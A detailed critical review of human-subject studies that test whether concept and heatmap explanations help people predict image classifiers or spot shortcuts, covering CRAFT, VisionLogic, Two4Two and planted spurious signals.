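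The experiment also had no placebo concepts, such as randomly chosen crops for each label. In the earlier study, meaningless control heatmaps did not help people with huskies, but random crops might, because almost any crops from pictures that this model labels "wolf" will include a lot of snow. A group shown such crops might also have worked out the rule, simply because it had seen more of the model's decisions than the 15 examples given to the baseline group.

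### Why concepts might have hurt on the foxes

All three concept groups scored at least seven points below the baseline on the foxes, so Fel and colleagues understate the problem when they write that no method has yet exceeded the baseline and that more work is needed. Weighted by group size, the three groups averaged about 50.3% correct predictions, almost exactly what guessing would produce. The baseline group scored a modest 59.9%, but those participants had learned something from the examples that people who saw concepts apparently either had not learned or had stopped using.

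The concepts may have looked sensible. If the top concepts for both foxes were ears, muzzles and fur, a participant could reasonably conclude that the model recognises foxes properly and start naming the animal, which would score 50% on this balanced test. Confused participants who guessed at random would also score 50%, so readers cannot tell the two groups apart from the published averages. They could do so from the answers to individual photographs, because participants who named the animal would be right mainly on the photographs the model classified correctly.

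CRAFT also extracts concepts for only one class at a time. A ranked list for "kit fox" shows what affects the kit fox score, and a separate list does the same for "red fox", but neither shows what makes the model choose one over the other. Herdt and Otero Baguer had the same problem with their separate lists for huskies and malamutes. Separate lists are enough when the model tells the classes apart by snow and grass.

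Crops can also be as ambiguous as heatmaps. A crop of a fox's ear shows its shape, its colour, the length of its fur and some of the background, and the viewer has to guess which of these the network responds to. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts are hard to define and suggest adding captions. The result shows that ranked crops were not enough to tell people what the model detects, at least for these two foxes. It doesn't refute the idea that people need to know this.

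### A baseline borrowed from an earlier study

Every baseline, control and heatmap figure in the 2023 results is identical to the one that Colin and colleagues had published. Fel and colleagues recruited new participants only for the three concept conditions:

| Participants after exclusions | Full CRAFT | Global only | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 32 | 22 | 22 |
| Leaves | 32 | 31 | 24 |
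| Kit fox or red fox | 22 | 26 | 31 |

The reported total for the huskies is 84, but the groups add up to 76. The published percentages fit the group sizes well (for example, 203 correct out of 224 is 90.6%), so the total is probably wrong.

Each person took part in only one condition. Fel and colleagues recruited no new baseline group, and they do not report assigning people to conditions at random or how many people they excluded. The screening removed anyone who failed the practice task, so if that task was harder with concepts than with heatmaps, the people left in the concept groups would have been more capable.

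The abstract states that CRAFT "significantly improves on two of the three test scenarios", but the paper reports no significance test for the prediction results. The earlier study's results are a rough guide to which differences would be significant. On the huskies, with about 30 people per group, a gain of 9.5 points over the baseline was not significant and a gain of 12.4 points was. By that standard, full CRAFT's 33-point lead over the baseline is far too large to be chance, and its 12-point lead over Grad-CAM is borderline. Its lead of just under 10 points over the global-only version would probably not be significant, nor would ACE's 9-point lead over the baseline. On the leaves, gains in the earlier study became significant at about 8 points. Both versions of CRAFT gained more than that over the baseline, but neither came close to beating the best heatmap by that much.

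Significance tests assume that the groups differ only by chance and by the explanation they saw. That assumption is fair when participants are randomly assigned at the same time. When one group comes from a later study, the groups may also differ in who signed up. Suppose concepts had no effect, but the later participants scored six points higher because they were more experienced with such tasks. The result would look like a six-point benefit from concepts, and recruiting more people for the concept groups would make this false benefit look more certain.

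Colin and colleagues gave priority to Mechanical Turk workers with the Master qualification or 10,000 completed tasks, while Fel and colleagues required 5,000 tasks. If less experienced workers do worse, the lower requirement would make CRAFT look less useful than it is. Returning workers could have the opposite effect, because someone who had already done the husky task might remember what the classifier relied on. Fel and colleagues do not say whether they barred people who had taken part before.

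Any such difference directly changes the Utility score. If a new baseline group had scored 70% on the huskies instead of 61.6%, full CRAFT's Utility would have been 1.35, about the same as Grad-CAM's published score. If a new baseline group had scored 52% on the foxes, CRAFT would have appeared to have no effect there instead of a harmful one.

A general change in the participants can't explain both results, however. If the later participants were better at the task, the gain on the huskies is overstated, but the harm on the foxes is understated. If they were worse, the reverse is true. Each task had its own participants, so separate differences could still have pushed the two results in opposite directions, but they seem very unlikely to explain the whole 33-point gain on the huskies. The smaller differences are much less certain, including whether CRAFT or the best heatmaps did better.

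The comparison between CRAFT and ACE does not rely on the old baseline, because Fel and colleagues recruited both groups for the same study under the same rules. Full CRAFT's lead of more than 23 points over ACE on the huskies is some of the better evidence in the paper that the choice of concept method matters. The evidence would be stronger if participants had been assigned at random and if CRAFT's inventors had not helped run the test. All four people who wrote the earlier study also co-wrote *CRAFT*.

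Recruiting a new baseline group and a new Grad-CAM group for each task would have been cheap at the earlier study's price of about $50 per group. Comparing the old and new baselines would also have shown directly whether the participants had changed. A later study with new participants got a different result for CRAFT.

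## A repeat with new participants: the VisionLogic study

The study of VisionLogic, a newer method, repeated the husky and fox tasks with new participants in every condition, including the baseline that Fel and colleagues had borrowed. People who saw CRAFT's concepts correctly predicted about 61% of the husky classifier's outputs, compared with about 94% in 2023, and did worse than people who saw no explanation. People who saw VisionLogic's explanations predicted 85% correctly.

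The first version of the VisionLogic paper appeared in March 2025, and its abstract does not mention an experiment on people. The experiment was probably added in a later revision, because the paper cites the website of Prolific, the service used to recruit participants, with an access date of 24 April 2025.

### How VisionLogic ties a feature to a part of the picture

VisionLogic works on the last layer of a network, where each picture is represented by a list of numbers called features. To get the score for "wolf", the network multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. VisionLogic selects the few features whose contributions are enough to reproduce the network's prediction. It then sets a threshold for each one and treats the feature as "on" when its value reaches the threshold.

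At this point a feature is only a number, and nobody knows what it responds to. To find out, VisionLogic searches for the part of the photograph that keeps the feature on:

1. Draw a large box on the photograph.
2. Blur everything inside the box and run the network again. The feature must switch off.
3. Run the network on the contents of the box alone. The feature must switch on.
4. If the box passes both tests, try random smaller boxes inside it, each with about 90% of its area. Continue until no smaller box passes.

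Suppose a feature has the value 5 for a husky on snow, and its threshold is 3. Blurring the dog's head only lowers the value to 4.8, which is still above the threshold, so a box around the head fails. Blurring the lower part of the image lowers the value to 1, and the lower part on its own gives 4, so a box around that part passes. After ten successful rounds of shrinking, the box covers about a third of its original area.

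CRAFT and ACE group pieces of pictures that produce similar activations. VisionLogic's developers object that similarity alone does not prove that a piece of the picture causes the feature to respond, so they alter the picture itself. The objection is reasonable, although Fel and colleagues did test whether removing a concept from the activations changed the class score. VisionLogic's test also depends on what replaces the hidden region, as LIME's does. The developers prefer blurring to random noise, which can make the network's output unstable. But blurred snow is still white, so a feature that responds to plain white might stay on.

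A box that passes both tests can still be hard to interpret. One feature in a standard network responded to both fox ears and the tops of churches, perhaps because both are triangular. Other features respond to a whole squirrel or a whole church and stay active when any single part is hidden. The box then surrounds the entire object, so a viewer learns very little from it.

VisionLogic can also combine its features into written rules for each class. The developers left these rules out of the experiment to make the comparison with the other methods fairer, so participants saw only the boxes.

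### Five groups on the husky task

After screening, the researchers analysed the answers of 465 people. Participants received $2 for a task of eight to ten minutes and needed an approval rate above 98% on earlier Prolific tasks. Each person took part in one of five conditions: no explanation, a control explanation, ACE, CRAFT or VisionLogic.

The procedure followed that of Colin and colleagues, with three rounds of training and seven test photographs after each. The training sets contained 5, 10 and 15 photographs. People studied 15 examples in all, as in the original experiment, if those numbers are running totals, or 30 if the sets were separate. During the test, a panel showed all the training examples, whereas the original experiment showed only the last five.

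| Husky or wolf | People | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Average | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 25 | 65.7% | 68.6% | 70.3% | 68.2% | 1.00 |
| Control | 31 | 55.3% | 63.6% | 70.0% | 63.0% | 0.92 |
| ACE | 40 | 60.4% | 71.1% | 74.6% | 68.7% | 1.01 |
| CRAFT | 35 | 55.5% | 60.8% | 65.3% | 60.5% | 0.89 |
| VisionLogic | 30 | 74.8% | 90.0% | 91.0% | 85.3% | 1.25 |

VisionLogic did significantly better than every other condition: the baseline (p = 0.030), the control (p = 0.0004), ACE (p = 0.024) and CRAFT (p < 0.001). These p-values include a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each original p-value by ten, the number of possible pairs among five groups. The correction is needed because making more comparisons increases the probability of finding a significant difference by chance.

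The lead over the baseline is 17 points. Judging by the published spread of scores, the true benefit is plausibly between about 7 and 27 points. Because the researchers recruited both groups for the same study, this is stronger evidence than the 2023 comparison that a concept method can help people find a background shortcut.

The instructions told participants that anyone who did not see an explanation was in the control group and should try their best anyway. This may have favoured the explanations, because people who know they are in a control group may put in less effort. Still, this control group did better than the one in 2022.

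It is also unclear how much the concepts contributed to the result. People saw a photograph with a box showing where the network had found something, and they had to work out what it was, much like with a heatmap. In 2022, people who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps averaged 82.5% on their version of the husky task, only three points less than VisionLogic's group. The new study had no heatmap group, so it cannot show whether VisionLogic's boxes are better than an ordinary heatmap.

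### Why the researchers compared ranks

Colin and colleagues had used analysis of variance, which compares the differences between group averages with the spread of scores inside the groups. Its p-values depend on the assumptions that the scores in each group follow a bell curve and that all the groups are about equally spread out. VisionLogic's developers planned to use the same analysis but checked the assumptions first. On the husky task, the scores of three of the five groups did not fit a bell curve. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so when a task is easy, most people score near the top and a few who never understood it score far lower.

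They therefore switched to the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ignores the scores themselves and uses only their order. It ranks all participants from lowest to highest and computes

H = 12 / (N(N + 1)) × Σ(Rᵢ² / nᵢ) − 3(N + 1)

where N is the total number of people, nᵢ is the number in group i and Rᵢ is the sum of that group's ranks. Suppose three people without explanations score 57%, 62% and 67%, and three people with explanations score 86%, 95% and 100%. The rank sums are 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 and 4 + 5 + 6 = 15, and H is 12/42 × (36/3 + 225/3) − 21, or about 3.86. If the weakest person had scored 5% instead of 57%, the first group's average would have dropped by 17 points, but H would have stayed the same. One hopeless participant therefore cannot distort the result.

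When H is large enough, a follow-up called Dunn's test compares the groups in pairs, and the p-values above come from it.

For the huskies, the choice of test hardly matters. An analysis of variance based on the published averages and variances gives F(4, 156) of about 7.3, which is also far beyond what chance would be likely to produce. It matters more for the task with otters and beavers, where the Kruskal-Wallis test gives p = 0.009 and an analysis of variance would give about 0.05. (The main text of the paper prints the first figure as 0.00088, ten times too small. The full test output in the appendix has the right value.)

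### What happened to CRAFT

CRAFT's result on the huskies is hard to reconcile with the one from 2023:

| Average accuracy, husky or wolf | Earlier studies | VisionLogic study |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 61.6% | 68.2% |
| Control | 58.6% | 63.0% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 68.7% |
| CRAFT | 94.5% | 60.5% |

Small group sizes can't explain the 34-point gap. With 35 people and the published spread of scores, chance would move CRAFT's new average by only about six points in either direction.

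A general difference between the participants is also an unlikely cause. If Prolific's workers were worse at this kind of task than those on Mechanical Turk, the baseline should have fallen as well, and it rose by nearly seven points. ACE's score barely moved. Nor was the new classifier impossible to predict, because VisionLogic's group reached 91% in the last session. Whatever changed must have affected CRAFT in particular. (It is possible that the 2023 figure was the unusual one, if that study happened to attract returning workers who knew about the snow, but the ACE group would have had the same opportunity.)

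The most obvious possible cause is the way the researchers displayed the explanations. The new study used boxes for all three methods, and participants apparently did not see CRAFT's ranked crops. In 2023, participants who saw those crops without the concept maps still reached 84.8% accuracy.

A box is also a poor way to mark snow. In a photograph divided into ten rows and ten columns, snow might cover the lower eight rows, with a dog four columns wide and seven rows high standing in the middle of it. A heatmap can colour only the snow, but the smallest box that contains all the snow covers 80 squares, including all 28 that the dog occupies. A participant who sees a box around a husky will probably conclude that the network is relying on the husky. This is less of a problem for VisionLogic because its search keeps shrinking the box, and a small patch of snow beside the dog may be enough to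 keep the feature on.

The researchers used boxes for every method because people may do better with a more attractive display even when the method behind it found nothing more useful. But VisionLogic already produces boxes, while the other methods' explanations had to be converted to them. Colin and colleagues had warned against such conversions. They criticised an earlier experiment for simplifying some explanations to make the task easier for participants, arguing that an explanation's complexity is part of what a user has to deal with.

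The two studies arguably tested different things. The 2023 experiment tested the whole CRAFT package as its inventors meant people to use it, and the later one tested the regions that CRAFT picks out, with most of the package removed. Both tests are worth doing, but someone choosing a tool for a real classifier needs to know how the whole package performs.

The display may not fully explain CRAFT's low score, however. The boxes may have reduced CRAFT to a crude heatmap, but even the weakest heatmaps in 2022 gave 65.6% on the huskies, whereas CRAFT's group scored 60.5%, slightly below the people who saw control explanations. So the boxes may often have marked the wrong thing. Different photographs or a differently trained classifier could have contributed, since CRAFT extracts its concepts anew for each model. Fel and colleagues caution that it needs enough pictures of a class to find good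 concepts, and a set of huskies and wolves put together for one experiment may not be large.

Running CRAFT also involves choosing a layer of the network and a number of concepts. A method's inventors know which settings work, while people who run it as a rival to their own method have less reason to find out. CRAFT beat ACE by more than 23 points on the huskies when CRAFT's inventors ran the test in 2023, and VisionLogic beat ACE by nearly 17 when VisionLogic's inventors ran the later study. This advantage can arise without bad faith, but it is a reason to discount the winner's margin in both studies.

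The published results do not separate the effect of the boxes from the effects of the settings, the photographs and the classifier. A team with no stake in either method could separate them with a fairly small experiment, using one husky classifier and showing CRAFT's concepts to one group in their original form and to another as boxes. Paying 30 people in each group would cost about $120 in total. Until someone does this, neither 94% nor 61% is a good estimate of what CRAFT does for people in general.

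### Otters, beavers and the ceiling

The leaf photographs from the 2022 study were no longer available, so VisionLogic's developers replaced them with images of otters and beavers. Both sets were meant to test whether explanations help people notice subtle visual clues.

| Otter or beaver | People | Average accuracy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 22 | 89.0% | 1.00 |
| Control | 22 | 88.8% | 1.00 |
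| ACE | 27 | 85.5% | 0.96 |
| CRAFT | 25 | 89.4% | 1.00 |
| VisionLogic | 18 | 98.1% | 1.10 |

The clues seem to have been obvious enough. Most people already know that a beaver has a flat tail, though few can sort leaves into plant families. If the classifier is usually right, people can predict its outputs from what they already know, without learning anything about the classifier.

With a baseline of 89.0%, the highest possible Utility is 1 / 0.89, or about 1.12. Researchers call this a ceiling effect, because the baseline is so high that even a good explanation can improve on it only slightly. VisionLogic's Utility of 1.10 is close to that maximum, though lower than its 1.25 on the huskies. The VisionLogic group made 7 wrong predictions out of 378, and the baseline group made 51 out of 462. VisionLogic therefore reduced the error rate by 83% on the otters and beavers, compared with 54%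 on the huskies.

Even so, VisionLogic was not significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.16), though it was significantly better than ACE (p = 0.0045) and CRAFT (p = 0.031). Doing better than ACE does not show that an explanation is useful, because ACE's group averaged more than three points below the group given no explanation.

VisionLogic was significantly better than CRAFT but not significantly better than the baseline, even though CRAFT's average was slightly higher than the baseline's. This is possible partly because Dunn's test compares ranks instead of averages. The baseline scores were more spread out, and a few very poor participants can pull down a group's average without changing its ranks much. Group size also affects the result. The baseline and CRAFT were probably about equally good on this task, and VisionLogic's lead over CRAFT passed the arbitrary threshold for significance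 while its lead over the baseline did not.

A p-value of 0.16 is also weak evidence that VisionLogic had no effect. Before the correction for ten comparisons it was about 0.016, so the difference would have counted as significant if the researchers had planned to compare VisionLogic only with the baseline. The groups were also small, with 18 and 22 people. When many participants in both groups get everything right, their scores tie and a rank test has little power to detect a difference, so harder photographs would have been more informative than more participants.

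### Foxes that people could already predict

The new fox task has the same name as the one from 2022, but people found it far easier:

| Kit fox or red fox | People | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Average | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 35 | 84.1% | 89.0% | 84.1% | 85.7% | 1.00 |
| Control | 35 | 80.8% | 79.2% | 79.2% | 79.7% | 0.93 |
| ACE | 45 | 80.6% | 83.2% | 76.2% | 80.0% | 0.93 |
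| CRAFT | 40 | 76.8% | 81.8% | 76.8% | 78.5% | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | 35 | 84.1% | 84.5% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 0.98 |

In 2022 the baseline group averaged 59.9% on a set of photographs, half of which the model misclassified. The new baseline group scored 84.1% after five examples. If the network had also misclassified half of the new photographs, these participants would have had to work out almost immediately which foxes it gets wrong, and no group in the earlier studies came close to doing that.

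More likely, the model was right on most of the new photographs. Suppose each test had seven photographs and the model was wrong on one of them. Someone who named every fox correctly but learned nothing about the model would then score 85.7%, exactly the baseline group's average. The match may be a coincidence, because some participants must have mixed up the foxes, and the number of model errors in the test can't be worked out from the scores alone. Still, the scores make it very doubtful that the errors were balanced as they were in 2022.

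The task was meant to test whether explanations help people understand a model's failures, and it can hardly do that when it includes few failures. The Utility of 0.98 here is also not an improvement on the 0.87 that CRAFT scored on the foxes in 2023, because 0.98 is 83.8% divided by 85.7%, while 0.87 comes from accuracies between 50% and 60%.

The VisionLogic paper acknowledges that no method beat the baseline on the foxes, but it describes VisionLogic's result as a substantial improvement over ACE and CRAFT, and as a sign that its concepts give people useful guidance about a model's failures. A caption also refers to significant improvements in all three tasks. The paper's own tests do not support these claims. The five fox groups did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.058), and the corrected p-value for VisionLogic against each of the other groups was 1. People who saw VisionLogic's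 boxes did about two points worse than people who saw none.

One possible reason the boxes did not help is that a box shows where a feature responds, but not what it responds to there. In the developers' examples from photographs of foxes, two different features both respond to the ears. If both kinds of fox activate the same ear feature, a box around the ears looks the same whichever label the network chooses. A participant would need to know which property of the ears matters, such as their size relative to the head. It is still unknown whether VisionLogic would help with the 2022 photographs, where half of the outputs were wrong.

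## When people are not told what to look for: synthetic animals and unknown shortcuts

When experimenters plant a cue, such as the snow in the husky task, they can check participants' answers against it. But snow is large and easy to name. A network that reads X-rays might rely on a small tag that one hospital puts on its images, and an engineer might never think to check for it.

Two studies from 2022 planted cues that were harder to find. In one, people who saw automatically found concepts did worse than random guessing. In the other, a concept method led people to reject a flawed network only when the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts.

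### Peeky and Stretchy

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, used a program called Two4Two to draw two kinds of abstract animal, each made of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs moves inwards on a "Peeky" and outwards on a "Stretchy". The program also controls the animal's colour, block shape and posture, and the background colour. An earlier description, *Two4Two* (2021), notes that the animals are simple enough to explain in a participant's instructions.

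A number from 0 to 1 gives the position of the moving legs. Peekies go up to 0.52 and Stretchies start at 0.48, so between those values the legs fit either animal equally well. The researchers then planted two more cues:

- **Colour:** When the legs were ambiguous, Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies more likely to be blue. When the legs were clear, colour gradually became random. Colour therefore helped a network exactly where the legs did not.
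- **Block shape:** Clear Peekies mostly had cubic blocks and clear Stretchies mostly had round ones. When the legs were ambiguous, shape was random, so it added nothing to what the legs already showed.

Background and posture had no connection with the type of animal.

A network does not necessarily use every cue in its training pictures. To find out what this one used, Sixt and colleagues changed one attribute at a time and recorded the effect on its output:

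| Attribute changed | Outputs that flipped | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | 41.7% | 0.933 |
| Colour of the animal | 7.1% | 0.751 |
| Shape of the blocks | 3.9% | 0.307 |
| Bending of the body | 3.6% | 0.000 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.006 |

R² is the share of the variation in the network's score that a straight-line relation with the attribute explains. A value near zero means that changing the attribute does not move the score in a consistent direction. The network clearly used colour. It used shape only weakly, since changing the shape flipped hardly more outputs than bending the body did, but the effect was at least partly consistent. The answer key classed background and posture as irrelevant, and legs, colour and shape as relevant, although shape is debatable.

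### Three ways of showing one network

The 240 participants in the main study came from Prolific and earned about £11.45 an hour, including £0.40 for each correct answer. They watched three tutorial videos and had to pass comprehension tests. The researchers then randomly gave each person one of three displays, each with ten rows of five pictures:

1. **Sorted pictures.** Ordinary pictures of the animals appeared in five columns according to the network's score, from "very certain" for one animal, through "unsure", to "very certain" for the other. This was the baseline.
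2. **Counterfactuals.** Each row showed one animal changing step by step as the network's score moved from Peeky to Stretchy. The network was invertible, which means that it could also run backwards and turn altered activations into a picture.
3. **Concepts.** The display showed five automatically found patterns, with example pictures in which the matching regions were highlighted.

The concept method was a relative of CRAFT that also splits a table of activations into patterns. CRAFT doesn't allow negative numbers, which makes its concepts easier to picture, but this network's activations included them, so Sixt and colleagues had to drop that restriction. They extracted ten patterns and kept the five that correlated most with the network's score. The correlations were only 0.21 to 0.34. The highest accounts for about 12% of the variation in the score, so even someone who understood that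 concept perfectly would have learned little about the decision.

Participants marked each of the five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the network and explained why. Guessing would score 50%. Participants did not know which attributes mattered, but they had a list of candidates, which an engineer with an unfamiliar network would lack.

| Correct answers | Sorted pictures | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
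|---|---|---|---|
| People after exclusions | 71 | 62 | 59 |
| Legs (relevant) | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Average | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Before collecting the data, the researchers registered their predictions that concepts would do worse than the sorted pictures and that counterfactuals would do better. Concepts did do worse (p < 0.001), but the small lead for counterfactuals was not significant (p = 0.44).

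Counterfactuals helped more people notice the colour cue, but they also misled some people about the background, which changed very slightly from picture to picture. When the researchers measured these changes with a second network, the background changed by 0.045 on average and the animal's colour by 0.440. Twenty-one participants noticed the change in the background, and 12 of them concluded that it mattered.

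### How concepts led people to the wrong answers

The concept group scored below 50% on every attribute. About 81% thought the background mattered, while only 32% thought the animal's colour did. Confused people who guess should score about 50%, so something in the display must have pushed them towards wrong answers. The researchers excluded 21 of the 80 people in this group, compared with 9 in the baseline group, for copied answers or serious misunderstandings. Removing these people should have raised the group's score, so the exclusions are unlikely to explain the result.

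The written answers suggest one cause. Many participants expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently. One complained that "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted". Colour, block shape and posture all occupy the same pixels, so a highlight over the whole animal cannot show which of them matters. Concept explanations were supposed to solve this problem, which heatmaps also have.

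The factorisation may also have picked out patterns that matter little to the output, because it selects patterns by how well they reproduce the activations. An invertible network has to retain enough information to reconstruct the whole picture, including the background. At the layer that feeds the final decision, changing the background altered the activations slightly more than changing the animal's colour did (60.3 against 53.8 on the same scale), although the output hardly depended on the background. The same could easily happen at the earlier layer the concepts came from. An ordinary classifier can discard more irrelevant information, and CRAFT also ranks its concepts by their effect on the output. The result is therefore strong evidence against this set of concepts, shown in this way, but weaker evidence against concept explanations in general.

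### Why sorted pictures are hard to beat

Most prediction tests compare explanations with a weaker baseline than sorted pictures. In the husky task, Colin and colleagues showed the baseline group up to 15 photographs in small batches, each with only the model's label. The people given sorted animals saw 50 pictures at once, arranged by the network's confidence. If they suspected that colour mattered, they could compare the columns to see whether one side was bluer.

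The sorted pictures can't be unfaithful either, because they contain only the network's actual outputs. People find real biases this way. Sixt and colleagues mention Twitter's image-cropping algorithm, which ordinary users discovered favoured white people over people of colour.

The arrangement shows which attributes go together with the output, but not which ones the network uses, and this weakness happened to help it in this experiment. Because most clear Peekies had cubic blocks, these would have been common on the Peeky side even if the network had ignored shape. The 93% who marked shape as relevant got credit for an answer they would probably also have given about a network that used only the legs. If the answer key had counted shape as irrelevant, the averages would have been about 64% for the sorted pictures, 68% for counterfactuals and 39% for concepts, which leaves their order unchanged.

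Sorted pictures also work poorly for cues that are only tendencies. In a preliminary study with the sorted pictures alone, 86% of people recognised that the legs mattered, but only 49% recognised that colour did. Many participants expected every picture to fit a rule, so a single blue Stretchy made them dismiss colour. The husky classifier of 2016 was easier in this respect because participants saw no exceptions to its rule.

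Marking colour as relevant is also a different skill from predicting an output. The network classified 96.7% of test pictures correctly, so a prediction test could only reveal whether people knew about the colour cue if it included many animals with ambiguous legs. Someone can also correctly mark colour as relevant without knowing whether red indicates Peeky or Stretchy. Sixt and colleagues decided against a prediction test because people had done so badly in the one with cats and horses. Their 32% for concepts and the 94% for CRAFT on the huskies therefore measure different things.

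### Tags, stripes and blur

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) start with an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag, and they ask whether an explanation could alert her.

To find out, they planted three signals in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of ten dog breeds. The signals were a small text tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. Each signal went with a single class. For example, they pasted the tag onto the training X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They then checked how much each network relied on its signal:

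Spurious score = P(output is class j after adding the signal | output was not class j before)

If a network gives 100 untagged X-rays a label other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag changes 90 of those labels to "pre-puberty", its score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and all classes.

They tested four kinds of heatmap, TCAV, and a method that ranks the training pictures by their influence on an output. When a picture contained the tag, the heatmaps usually marked it. On the dogs, the heatmaps' similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag was between 0.71 and 0.88, where 1 means identical. For the blurred background, the similarity was only 0.29 to 0.35.

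Heatmaps also highlighted the tag when the network did not use it. When normal networks were shown tagged dogs, their heatmaps had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.81 to the tag-only map, almost as high as for the networks that relied on the tag. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted therefore couldn't be sure that anything was wrong. *Feature salience* (2026) similarly concludes from experiments with watermarks and lightness that explanations reflect how conspicuous a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task.

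TCAV raised fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only medically sensible concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the scores of a normal network and one that relied on the tag did not differ significantly, so TCAV would not have alerted an engineer who did not already suspect the tag.

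Even a test for the right concept can give misleading results. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that directions obtained by training a linear classifier, as TCAV does, often rely heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. For example, a direction meant to represent snow might partly represent pale skies or bare trees.

ACE could find a tag that nobody suspects, but only if it cuts the tag out as a separate segment. Adebayo and colleagues found that ACE's segmentation algorithms did this in only 25% of the tagged examples and were ineffective for stripes and blur. CRAFT avoids this problem by using random crops. But a viewer would still have to notice that the crops in a set were all blurred, when they might also all show grass.

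### What a warning changed

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to assess networks that classify dog breeds. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. One group received an explicit warning about possible spurious signals and the other did not. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings:

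| | No warning: normal network | No warning: spurious network | Warning: normal network | Warning: spurious network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV gave a spurious network a median below the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective for people who don't know about the signal. (One of them, Been Kim, was also the lead author of the TCAV paper.)

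The medians suggest that the explanations may have made unwarned people somewhat more doubtful of the spurious network, but not doubtful enough to reject it. Without a warning, people who saw any of the three explanations gave the spurious network a lower median rating than people who saw only outputs, and the paper marks these results as statistically significant. TCAV users rated the spurious network one point below the normal one whether or not they had a warning, because the warning lowered both ratings equally. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show much more.

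The rating is also an indirect measure. As with the 2016 question about trust, a person might reject a network for reasons unrelated to the planted signal, or accept it despite having found the signal. In their pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people judged a network fit for use even when they knew it was biased, so they asked about individual attributes instead.

Participants in the husky task were not warned about the shortcut either, so the lack of warning cannot fully explain why people miss shortcuts. The task's designers chose photographs that showed the cue, and "it's the snow" is a natural guess. A hospital tag is just as easy to name, but an engineer who happens to inspect only untagged X-rays will never see it. People can miss blur even when it is visible, because when they look at a photograph of a dog they tend to think about the things in it and not about how sharp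 the background is.

### Were the tests too hard on explanations?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations often contain information about an unknown shortcut even when people can't see it. They replaced the human viewer with a separate network. For each planted signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, and generated explanations from all of them. The separate network learned from the explanations of 140 of these networks to tell the two kinds apart, and was then tested on the other 60, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

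On one set of simple rendered shapes, the second network was right 99% to 100% of the time from heatmaps, but only 57% to 72% from concepts. On another set, it was right 71% to 74% of the time from concepts, which again did worse than influential training pictures in every comparison and worse than heatmaps in two of three. The heatmaps often contained the information even when the signal was unrelated to both the picture and its class, and when a person would have seen nothing odd.

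This does not help the engineer much, because she has only one network and no collection of networks with the same fault. The second network was trained on 70 such examples, so the signal was hardly unknown. The experiment also used pictures far simpler than X-rays and a concept method other than TCAV or CRAFT.

Cardozo and colleagues do raise a good objection to how the earlier study measured heatmaps. On a toy example, a perfect heatmap scored 1.000 on the similarity measure for known signals, and a heatmap of pure noise scored 0.965. High similarity scores, including those behind the false alarms on dogs, may therefore be weaker evidence than they seem.

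Another objection is that animals made of blocks are too unlike photographs to tell us much about real classifiers. Sixt and colleagues considered using more natural pictures. In one existing dataset, objects such as dogs are pasted onto unrelated backgrounds such as bamboo forests, but the results look so artificial that participants would easily suspect the background. They argue that their animals preserve a difficulty found in real photographs, where several features can occupy the same pixels. In photographs of faces, for example, signs of race and gender overlap. They think a method that fails on the block animals would probably also fail on such photographs.

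That answer is convincing for overlapping features, but it doesn't apply to snow, which lies beside the dog rather than overlapping it. Concept explanations could fail on Peeky and Stretchy and still work well on huskies. The foxes are more like the block animals, because the colour, length and texture of their fur are all in the same place.

### Shortcuts that nobody planted

People can also find shortcuts in networks trained on natural photographs. In *Salient ImageNet* (2021), crowd workers judged whether each of the five most important features for 232 ImageNet classes showed the main object, the background or a separate object. For each feature, they saw the five photographs that activated it most, with heatmaps and versions altered to exaggerate the feature. They assigned 160 of the 1,160 features to the background or a separate object. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*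 (2022) extended this to all 1,000 classes and found 630 such features out of 5,000. In 15 classes, all five features were of this kind.

The workers did not know in advance which shortcut to expect, and the displays resemble concept explanations. However, the question told them what kind of thing to look for, there was no answer key, and no one did the same job without the displays. To check suspicious features that people had identified in a similar way, *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) collected photographs that contained the feature but not the object, and that at least two of four classifiers still assigned to the object's class. A person who has seen such photographs can make a specific prediction about the next one.

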